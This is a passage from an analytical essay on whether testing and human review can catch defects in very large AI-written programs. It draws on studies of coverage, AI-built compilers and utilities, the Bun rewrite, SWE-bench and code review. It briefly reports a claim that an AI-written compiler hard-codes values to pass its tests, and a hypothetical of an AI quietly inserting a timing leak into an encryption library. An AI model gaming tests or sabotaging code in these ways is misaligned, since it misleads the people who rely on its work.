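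Length is also a weak predictor of how many faults engineers find. In the five Ericsson releases, the correlation between a module's size and its number of faults was between 0.06 and 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In another large, long-lived system, Graves, Karr and colleagues found that the number of times people had changed a piece of code predicted its faults better than its length did. If the same holds for code written by AI agents, a program they have rewritten many times may have more defects than a new one of the same length, so N should count changes as well as lines.

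None of these problems by itself makes a large program safer. One could restate the argument in terms of functions, changes or design decisions, and the threshold would still be about three expected independent mistakes. But the expected number of mistakes is hard to estimate, because an error rate measured on 200-line tasks may be too high or too low for a program of a million lines.

### LeCun's version of the argument

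The same formula has a better-known use in AI. Yann LeCun (2024), then the chief AI scientist at Meta, used it in a talk at Harvard to argue that autoregressive language models are "doomed". These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each on the text so far. LeCun writes e for the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)^n, and he adds that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

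Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that with a 1 percent error rate per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. At 0.1 percent, it halves about every 700 tokens, or 70 lines of code if a line has ten tokens.

The main assumption is that errors are independent, which LeCun calls "a very strong assumption" in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. By September 2025, according to the news site PPC Land, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors". Miranda accepts the algebra but lists two further assumptions, that e is the same at every position and that the system never recovers from an error.

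Recovery from errors makes a large difference over many steps. Suppose that a system on track has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, and a system that has gone wrong has a 10 percent chance of getting back on track at each step. Its chance of being on track levels off at about 91 percent. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is 0.004 percent. Miranda proposes a model of this kind for systems that work with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each step, and treats whether the model fits real systems as an experimental question.

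In the online debate *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one participant claims that LeCun is wrong because a model that reasons in writing can give a wrong answer, then detect and correct the mistake. The chance of error can therefore rise and then fall, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. Another participant replies that a model is trained mostly on text by people, so its own output takes it further and further from the kind of text it has been trained to continue.

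This objection is less damaging to the argument about code, which already allows for repair. LeCun's formula corresponds to the case where d is zero, and any errors that the generator catches and fixes raise d. Left to itself, the generator probably doesn't catch enough of them. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, says that recent studies have found models' attempts to correct their own output without outside feedback largely ineffective. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, describe a more specific weakness, in which models reliably fix an error attributed to someone else but fail to fix the identical error in their own writing. Coding agents have some help because they can run their code.

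*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that e is constant. It argues that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens carry real decisions, such as a factual claim or a logical operator, and that the rest become almost error-free as the text grows. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with 90 decisions, a 1 percent error rate gives a 40 percent chance of a correct answer if it applies only to the decisions, but a 0.004 percent chance if it applies to every token.

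But most of that gain comes from assuming fewer errors, not from where they fall. If the average over all 1,000 tokens stays at 1 percent and all the risk falls on the 90 decisions, each decision has an 11 percent chance of being wrong. The answer is then correct only 0.0025 percent of the time, slightly less than before, which is the same result as for files of unequal difficulty. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore need a further claim, that the number of decisions grows more slowly than the text or even stops growing. They offer this as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark. The hypothesis is plausible for an essay with one thesis, but a million-line program surely keeps adding decisions as it grows, unless much of it is repetition.

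Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that errors cluster, because after a wrong decision the model goes on writing text that fits it. That gives fewer separate mistakes for the same number of wrong tokens, which helps the chance of a clean result. Yet dependence between errors can also make things worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier errors stay in the text and raise the chance of later ones. If each expected earlier error adds a fraction c to the failure rate, and all steps are equally hard, the rate at step t is

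q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

where q is the rate with no earlier errors. With c at 0.01, the rate doubles about every 70 steps. The paper doesn't fit c to any data, so this is only a way of seeing how p could rise with length.

The most direct reply to LeCun is an experiment described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). A system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks, the solution takes more than a million steps, and the system got every one right. At each step, it asked a language model for the next move several times and chose among the answers by vote. If three answers are each wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and more votes reduce this further. Voting brought the expected number of errors close to zero, even though the generator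 was imperfect and the output was very long.

Programming is harder to divide up in this way. The correct move in the puzzle always follows from a simple rule, whereas many steps in a program depend on what the customer wanted. Voting also works only if errors differ from one attempt to the next. Arbuzov and colleagues note that voting does not help when a model lacks a fact, since every attempt then fails in the same way. If the specification leaves out the century rule and the model doesn't supply it, a hundred attempts will produce the same defective leap-year function, and the vote will select it.

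## What testing removes

A test detects a defect only if three things happen in the same run. The test executes the faulty code, the input makes that code produce a wrong value or take a wrong path, and the wrong result reaches something that the test compares with the right answer.

If a randomly chosen test gets through all three with probability q, then n independent tests find the defect with probability

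1 − (1 − q)^n

The leap-year function that lacks its century rule gives a wrong answer for three of any 400 consecutive years. For a test that picks one of those years at random, q is therefore 3/400, even though every such test executes the faulty line. A hundred such tests find the defect 53 percent of the time, and 400 find it 95 percent. But if the person who writes the tests also doesn't know the century rule, their tests for years such as 2100 will check for the wrong answer and pass, so q is zero however many tests they write.

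### A defect that full coverage misses

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, which measures only the first step. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a defect in code that he had written himself for Java's standard library. The code performs a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain it:

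```java
int low = 0;
int high = a.length - 1;
while (low <= high) {
    int mid = (low + high) / 2;
    int midVal = a[mid];
    if (midVal < key)
        low = mid + 1;
    else if (midVal > key)
        high = mid - 1;
    else
        return mid;
}
return -(low + 1);
```

Two tests on the list 10, 20, 30 are enough to execute every line and every branch, and both pass. One searches for 20, which is in the list, and the other for 25, which isn't.

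The defect is in the line that calculates the middle. A Java integer of this type can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. In a list of 1.5 billion elements, the first middle is at about 750 million. If the number being searched for is in the upper half, the program next adds 750 million to 1.5 billion. The sum is too large, so the program calculates the next middle as about minus one billion, and Java stops with an error. The line works correctly on any list of much less than a billion elements.

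The defect stayed in Java's library for about nine years until it broke a program. The binary search in a textbook by Jon Bentley had contained the same mistake, unnoticed, for two decades. Lists of a billion elements were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book, so for a long time hardly any test or user could have triggered the defect.

### How well coverage predicts what tests find

Low coverage is informative because tests can't detect a defect in code they never execute. High coverage is less clearly informative. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) measured the coverage of 31,000 test suites, assembled from the existing tests of five large Java programs, and their ability to detect artificial errors. Suites with more coverage detected more errors, but they also contained more tests. Among suites with the same number of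 tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was only low to moderate. Branch and condition coverage are stricter than line coverage but predicted detection no better.

Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed when they study coverage. Programmers raise coverage by adding tests, so the extra tests are part of how coverage helps. On this view, the 2014 result understates what a team gains by raising its coverage. Coverage still can't guarantee that code is free of bugs, since the binary search above already has all the coverage it can get.

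The artificial errors in these experiments come from mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these altered copies, or mutants, that fail a test. This is about the closest anyone gets to measuring d directly, because the number of planted errors is known.

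It measures d for planted errors, though, and those may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared the two using 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. For 73 percent of the faults, a test that exposed the real fault also caught mutants that the suite had previously missed. For the other 27 percent, the test caught no additional mutants, so the mutation score could not show that the suite had missed the fault. Bloch's defect would probably fall in this second group. A suite that used only short lists would miss it but could still catch nearly every mutant of the binary search, because a changed comparison goes wrong on short lists too.

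### Tests that share the code's mistakes

De Moura points out that testing finds nothing if the tests and code rest on the same wrong assumption. AI agents are at particular risk of this common-cause error because the same model often writes both the code and the tests.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) shows how misleading an agent's own tests can be. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten standard Linux utilities, about 66,000 lines, from their published manuals. One agent turned each manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, and the researchers added public tests where they existed. Other agents designed and wrote the program, and agents that had not written the code then audited it. The agents could not see or run the original programs.

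The new version of less, a program for viewing text files, accepted eleven options that did nothing, because it stored each setting but never used it. The defect went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some of the tests executed the code but checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything.

The new version of make, a tool for building large programs from their source files, did worse. It passed all of the agent-written tests and more than 20 rounds of audit, but could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other real packages, and needed about another week to fix the problems they found. They concluded that building real software was much stronger evidence than passing tests derived from the same manual as the code.

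Outside tests help but also miss some bugs. The new version of grep, a text-search tool, lacked an option described in its manual. Neither the agents' tests nor the original project's test suite detected the omission, and four audits missed it before a later one found it.

### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

One remedy is to have someone else write the tests, or even a second version of the program. Engineers of safety-critical systems had this idea in the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting mechanism picks the majority result. As with voting among a model's answers, the full benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

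*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million tests. Individually the versions were very reliable, and six of them never failed. But on 1,255 of the tests, two or more versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130 tests.

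The programmers had not copied from one another, but some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to go wrong in the same places. After proponents of N-version programming strongly criticized the experiment, Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently only for the particular problem they had set. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

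Writing a second version of a program used to cost about as much as writing the first. AI has made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with writing many versions from one specification. The gain depends on whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60 percent figure doesn't carry over to code, because the models were answering questions, not writing programs. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a second model's tests to be free of the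 first one's misunderstandings.

In a small comparison, Shafique and colleagues fuzzed human and AI versions of the same ten utilities, running each program on huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes and hangs. They had forbidden the AI agents to fuzz their own code, so neither side had prepared for the test in this study. Fuzzing exposed 19 distinct failures in the human versions and 5 in the AI versions, which were similar in total length.

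Of the 5 AI failures, 4 had the same cause as a failure in the human version. Three of these came from libraries that both versions use. In the fourth, both calculators tried to compute an extremely large power in full. A vote between the human and AI versions would not have caught any of the four. Because there were so few failures, and most came from shared libraries, they are better evidence of how programs are put together than of how models reason.

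The 19 to 5 result is good evidence that an AI system can write programs that crash less often than established ones. It reveals little about whether those programs do their job, because this kind of fuzzing counts a run as successful unless the program crashes or hangs, so an option that does nothing would pass. The AI version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, avoided one of the human version's crashes because it never sets a locale, which specifies the language and characters a program should expect. As a result, it silently discards any character outside the basic English set that a user types at its prompt. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes and hangs doesn't detect this fault.

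### An AI-written C compiler

The 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote had much better tests than most new programs. A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run, and people have been writing tests for C compilers for decades. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked almost without supervision, so the tests had to be nearly perfect or the agents would solve the wrong problem.

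Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in the main suites, the agents moved on to compiling real programs, including the Linux kernel. To locate errors there, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the error was in the files the new compiler had compiled. This method could not locate some errors, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together.

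The tests also caught cases where the agents broke their own work. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to stop the agents from submitting such changes. The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel, though it relied on GCC for one part of the process on ordinary PCs. It could build many other projects, but not all.

Outsiders then tested the compiler on random C programs generated by Csmith and YARPGen, two compiler-testing tools from John Regehr's research group. According to Regehr (2026), someone had posted results showing that the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr ran YARPGen himself, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix the compiler bug it exposed. After 11 repairs, tests on about 200,000 further programs from each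 tool found no more mistranslations.

A compiler with a 99 percent pass rate thus still got about one in seven Csmith programs wrong because of very few defects. Most of the 11 defects were basic, and Regehr compares them to the errors of someone who writes a compiler without reading the C standard closely. Several confused signed numbers with unsigned ones, which matters only for certain values, so a test could easily execute the faulty code and still get the right answer.

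De Moura complained that the compiler hard-codes values to pass its tests and would not generalise. He gives no example, and Regehr's result counts against the broader claim. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialised to its tests that nobody could make it handle C in general, but after 11 repairs it could handle everything that the two tools generate. The tools cover only a subset of C, and Regehr has no doubt that more defects of the same sort lie outside it, though nobody knows how many.

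### Half a million lines of Zig

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project. Anthropic had bought Bun, so Sumner was writing about his employer's model. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude at work, and added about a million lines.

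Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions of Bun. On one platform, the 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner says he skipped or deleted none of the tests. In the first full automated run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. He merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms.

By July the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and no longer did, and had fixed all of them. Two of them show how such defects get past more than a million checks:

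- In Zig, a line that checked a condition also did some necessary work. The Rust equivalent of that check disappears from the released version of a program and takes the work with it. In the developers' own debug version, everything ran correctly.
- The translation left a placeholder where the original had calculated a size. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. A test would have needed an enormous project to notice, but some users had one.

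The second resembles Bloch's defect, since the code works correctly until the data become large enough. It also exposed an older mistake in the Zig version, a line that could write just past the end of a list. The translation copied that line, and the lower limit made it reachable in practice for the first time.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and is on bad terms with Sumner, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the same tests had failed to catch the bugs in the Zig code, and asks why anyone should trust them with a million new lines. He has a point, since Sumner says the new release fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version, so at least that many had got past the team's checks.

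But in the translation, the tests were only meant to show that the new program behaves like the old one. They do that well for the behavior they cover. They can't reveal a defect that both versions have unless the team first adds a test for it.

Nineteen regressions in about a million added lines is about 0.019 per thousand lines, a fifth of what the 99.99 percent generator in the worked example would leave before any checks. This is a minimum because it counts only the regressions people had noticed within two months, when the new version was available only as a preview and inside Anthropic's own Claude Code. On 19 July, Willison (2026) confirmed that copies of Claude Code contained the Rust version, but found that Bun 1.4.0 still had no ordinary release. Continuous fuzzing had meanwhile run Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 more fixes.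 Sumner doesn't say how many of those defects came from the translation and how many were already in the Zig code.

### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Researchers have measured how often tests accept bad code in single repairs. In the SWE-bench benchmark, an AI system must fix a real problem reported in an open-source project. Its repair, or patch, counts as correct if it passes a chosen set of the project's tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined such patches from three AI tools and found that 7.8 percent counted as correct but failed other tests written by the projects' developers. Running the full test suite would have caught those patches.

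The researchers then generated new tests to find differences in behavior between each AI patch and the developers' patch. They found differences for 29.6 percent of the patches that had passed. A difference doesn't always mean the AI patch is wrong, since the problem report may allow several solutions. When the researchers inspected the differing patches by hand, they judged 28.6 percent of them certainly wrong, which is about 8 percent of all the patches that passed. Altogether, they estimate that weak tests had inflated the tools' success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

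Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *UTBoost*, using a language model to write additional tests for the benchmark. They found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. Both studies covered older tools, and newer models may well leave fewer wrong patches, but a better model doesn't fix the weakness in the tests.

Ordinary tests are even weaker on security. Shafique and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which agents added features to existing programs and researchers ran known attacks against the results. The best agent's code was both correct and secure only 23.8 percent of the time. That figure doesn't separate insecure code from code that didn't work, so it can't be used to estimate what tests miss.

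### One detection rate hides several

The formula for residual defects uses a single d for every defect, but in the cases above, the tests' chance of finding a defect depended heavily on its kind. The tests were good at finding code that broke existing behaviour if somebody had written a test for that behaviour, but poor at finding defects that appear only with rare values or very large inputs. They had no chance of finding that the generator had left out a feature if they never really exercised that feature.

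The average d correctly predicts how many defects one round of testing leaves, but it is misleading when used to predict the effect of more testing. Suppose a program has 100 defects, and tests have a 99 percent chance of finding each of 90 of them and no chance of finding the other 10. One round of testing leaves 10.9 defects on average, so d is 89.1 percent. If every defect had that same chance of being found, a second, independent round of equal quality would leave about 1.2. In this program it would leave about 10, because the tests still cannot reach those defects.

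In fact it leaves slightly more than 10, and 10 of those would remain after a hundred more rounds. Nearly all the tests would pass from the second round on, as they did for the version of make that could hardly build anything. The researchers exposed that version's defects with a different kind of test, trying to build the Linux kernel instead of checking features against the manual.

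## What human reviewers find

The last step of the argument is that humans cannot find the remaining defects. "Cannot find" could mean that people have no time to read the code, that they read it but overlook the defect, or that they would not recognise the defect even if someone showed them the right lines.

With more time, reviewers would read the code they hadn't reached, and another reviewer might catch what a distracted one missed. But more time and more reviewers won't help if nobody who reads the leap-year function knows the century rule.

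### The hours a million lines would take

In a comment under Schneier's post, David Leppik describes a programmer who expects to review 500 changed lines in an hour. At that rate, reading a million lines once takes 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. Leppik considers the expectation tempting but unrealistic. If careful reading is five times slower, at 100 lines an hour, the same code takes 10,000 hours, or between five and six working years.

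The AI agents that translated Bun added about a million lines in 11 days. Reading them all in another 11 days, at eight hours a day, would take 23 people at the faster speed and 114 at the slower one. That is expensive but possible for an important program. Reading the 40 million lines of the Toyota project would take 80,000 to 400,000 hours, which hardly any company would pay for.

Those hours would also turn up very few defects. In the worked example, tests and other checks catch 90 of the 100 defects in a million lines, which leaves one in every 100,000 lines. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would come across a defect every 200 hours. If they noticed 30 percent of the defects, they would find one about every 670 hours, or about four months of full-time reading. With a better generator, the search would take even longer because the remaining defects would be further apart. Limited money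 and patience therefore restrict how much code people can review, but they could still find any particular defect if they had a reason to look at that part of the code.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to review when a company writes much more code. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

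The company also had more active developers, so its total pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times the earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by giving more of the reviewing to AI tools.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
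| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silently approving roughly twice as many as before, as you would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and more code to review. The fall in comments doesn't prove that people read less closely, though, because a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without commenting.

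The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If every pull request had been of median length, a developer's monthly output would have risen from about 740 lines to about 2,700. At 100 lines an hour, reading that output carefully once would take 27 hours a month, up from 7.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which is a little generous, since the share of pull requests that developers did not merge rose from 9 to 15 percent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues rightly take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If weaker review had let through many more changes that broke things immediately, developers would have had to undo more of them.

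We can infer much less about hidden defects from a flat revert rate. A developer reverts a change only after somebody has noticed a failure, traced it to that change and decided that undoing it is better than repairing it, so unnoticed defects don't affect the rate. The number of pull requests also grew. If the share with a hidden defect stayed the same, the company was adding about three times as many hidden defects each month as before.

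The developers may also have been repairing bad changes instead of undoing them. He and colleagues estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer opened 2.6 times as many pull requests for bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring, but they call the link only suggestive because they had no data on which files each fix changed.

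N rose sharply at this company, and human readers' contribution to d probably fell. Whether d fell overall depends on how well the AI reviewers did, which He and colleagues did not measure.

### Review in open-source projects

Evidence from public projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 percent of merged pull requests written by people and AI together had no review or comment from anyone else.

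*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated each project's rate of unreviewed merges and found that the median was close to zero, both for code written by people and for code written by AI agents. Both results can be true if a minority of projects, perhaps those with only one active developer, merge most of the unreviewed code.

Projects that skip reviews seem to choose which ones to skip. They merged 69 percent of AI agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25 percent of the agents' bug fixes. For human changes, the rates ranged from 8 to 14 percent. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saying he always accepts the AI's changes and no longer reads them, but adds that Karpathy later described a more cautious routine for code he cares about. It is sensible to focus review on risky code, but skipping review of tests is questionable, since a weak test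 can miss defects in the code it is supposed to check.

When people do review AI-written code, they don't seem to approve it without scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that in open-source projects, pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones. Developers merged the agents' work faster, but the agents may have had easier tasks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labeled as AI took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other work in the same month, after adjusting for size.

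### What reviewers find when they read

To measure how often people overlook a defect, researchers plant one and count the reviewers who report it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them working developers, a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. Each version of the change contained an ordinary bug and one of two vulnerabilities. One was SQL injection, a textbook vulnerability in which the program pastes a user's input straight into a database command, so an attacker can add commands of their own. The other let an employee buy a negative number of vacation days and be paid for them.

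After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Planted defect | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Negative vacation days | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |
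| Ordinary bug | 146 | 76 (52%) | 0 | 70 (48%) |

If reviewers had missed these defects purely by chance, a second reading as good as the first would have caught each defect for the same share of the reviewers who had missed it. About 18 more reviewers would have found the SQL injection, and about 11 more would have found the negative vacation days. Even with the warning, 13 more found the first and 7 more found the second. A reviewer who has missed a defect once is apparently more likely than average to miss it again. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because the second look was optional for anyone who believed they had already found the vulnerability, and some had mistaken the ordinary bug for it.

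Reviewers find more vulnerabilities when they are told to look for them. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested this in *Supporting Developers in Vulnerability Detection during Code Review* (2022) with 150 people and two other vulnerabilities. The code wrote sensitive personal data into a log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can quickly break. Of 33 reviewers with no special instructions, 1 found the logging problem and 7 found the weak password protection. Of 41 reviewers told to look for security problems, 19 found the logging problem and 25 found the weak password protection. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference, and neither did years of professional experience.

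A reviewer, like a test suite, has no single detection rate. Among similar developers, the detection rate for one defect was 3 percent or 46 percent, depending on a short instruction. This is encouraging because an instruction is easy to give, but a team needs some idea of what kind of defect to look for, and telling reviewers to concentrate on security may draw their attention away from everything else.

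Reviewers could find a larger or smaller share of defects in real work. Braz and colleagues point out that people may pay more attention to software they are responsible for, and that larger changes are harder to review. Defects were also unusually common in their experiment, with two in about 140 lines. That is roughly 14 per thousand lines, about 140 times the rate of the generator in the worked example before any checks. Reviewers presumably find it harder to stay alert when nearly all the code they read is correct.

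There is less evidence on AI-written code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers in coding sessions with AI assistants. Most said they didn't fully trust AI with code where security matters, yet none mentioned security in their first request, and only 2 noticed security problems without being prompted. Uninstructed reviewers in the 2022 experiment did about as well with human-written code. The 2026 study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI made the developers less careful.

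### Heartbleed

De Moura uses Heartbleed to show that review can fail for years. A computer could send an OpenSSL server a short message, state the message's length, and ask for it back. As with the negative vacation days, the program used this outside number without checking it, so overstating the length made the server also send back other data from its memory.

If each person who read those lines had a 21 percent chance of noticing the bug, the same rate as for the vacation defect, ten independent readers would all have missed it about 9 percent of the time, and twenty less than 1 percent of the time. So it is surprising that the bug went unnoticed for two years only if many people were reading the code. Either few people examined that part of OpenSSL closely, or those who did tended to overlook the same thing.

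Once someone had pointed out the missing check, any competent C programmer could see the problem, and the fix took only a few lines.

### Adding more reviewers

Independent reviewers add up in the same way as independent tests. If each of k reviewers finds a share r of the defects, together they find

1 − (1 − r)^k

Five reviewers who each find 30 percent of the defects would together find 83 percent if their misses were independent. But suppose half of the defects are invisible to all of them because nobody on the team knows the relevant rule. Each reviewer then finds 60 percent of the visible half, and adding more reviewers like them can never raise the total above 50 percent.

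| Reviewers | Found if misses are independent | Found if half the defects are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

One reviewer's results can't distinguish the two cases, but by the fifth reviewer the difference is large. If tests leave an average of 10 defects in the worked example and all of them are visible to reviewers, five independent reviewers reduce the average to 1.7, and the program has a 19 percent chance of having none. If half are invisible, about 5 remain and the chance is 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the defects the tests missed are no harder for people to see than the ones the tests caught.

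Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. They share training and habits, and programmers working separately in Knight and Leveson's experiment erred together more often than chance would predict, as do AI models answering the same questions. The second readings in the vacation experiment also suggest that some defects are much harder for a given person to see than others. This is a reason to choose reviewers who know different things. If four web developers have all forgotten the same rule, a fifth adds little, but an accountant might notice the mistake at once.

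Studies of real projects conflict on whether extra reviewers help. Braz and colleagues cite several that found better security where more people had reviewed the code. They also cite *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Tejeda and colleagues, 2014), which contradicted this for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. These findings may be compatible. If developers ask more people to review risky code, the files with the most reviewers will have more vulnerabilities even when every reviewer helps.

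All of these detection rates come from accidental mistakes or from planted ones that imitate them. They don't apply to defects hidden on purpose, because someone hiding a defect will try to choose one that reviewers and tests tend to miss.

### Could people recognise the defect?

The strictest version of the claim is that people would fail to recognise a defect even when looking at the faulty lines. The experiments above do not test this directly, because the warning gave no location. But the researchers later showed everyone the vulnerability and asked those who had missed it why. For the negative vacation days, Braz and colleagues counted 10 mentions of inattention, 9 of focusing on other aspects of the code, 8 of mistaking the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, and 6 of lacking knowledge or experience. People may not know why they missed something, but these answers suggest that most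 of these reviewers could have recognised the vulnerability.

Lack of knowledge mattered more for other defects. Reviewers who missed the SQL injection even after the warning gave it as their most common explanation, as did uninstructed reviewers who missed the weak password protection. One reviewer looked at MD5 and judged it a good choice. Showing such a reviewer the right line wouldn't help, but other reviewers in the same experiment recognised the problem immediately.

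Some defects need knowledge that few programmers have. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted defects that violate only the conventions of a particular trade. In one, a program called for aircraft maintenance only when a plane had reached its limits on both flying hours and flight cycles, although reaching either limit should have been enough. The code is tidy and does something reasonable. The reviewers' success ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A programmer who has never worked in aviation would have the same difficulty, though an aircraft engineer might not.

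AI-written code might make bugs harder to recognize in general if people found the code difficult to understand. The evidence is mixed. Cotroneo et al. found that code from the older models was generally simpler and more repetitive than human code, which should make it easier to follow. He et al. cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended code written with AI help were at no disadvantage. But they also cite research in which AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their own code, and research linking AI tools to growing code complexity over time.

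These findings are compatible. A single AI-written function may be easy to read while the program as a whole becomes harder to understand, because it can be written without anyone working out how its parts fit together. That would matter most for defects that involve several places in the code rather than a single faulty line.

Meyer worried that faulty AI code tends to look right. A developer in *From Preventive to Reactive* shared this concern, saying that code "can look correct but still be insecure". Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci provide some evidence against it. In their experiment, people reviewing security repairs from automatic tools identified the wrong repairs more easily than the correct ones. The experiment took place in an academic setting with a limited range of tools and vulnerabilities, so the result may not apply to the best current models, whose mistakes could be subtler.

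De Moura imagines an AI system rewriting an encryption library so that one step takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key by timing the program. He calls such a defect invisible to code review. Most reviewers probably would miss it, since the program's answers are all correct, but a specialist who knows that the timing must not depend on the key would know to look for it. Mozilla likewise reports that an elite human researcher could have found every bug that its AI search of Firefox has turned up.

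## How often the remaining defects cause failures

A defect that nobody finds may cause little trouble. Its trigger rate is how often it causes a failure, per hour of use or per run. This rate depends on how people use the program as well as on the mistake in the code. For example, the leap-year function without its century rule never fails in a program that handles only dates from 1901 to 2099. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the reliability of an operating system also differs greatly between sites.

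### Testing removes the frequent failures first

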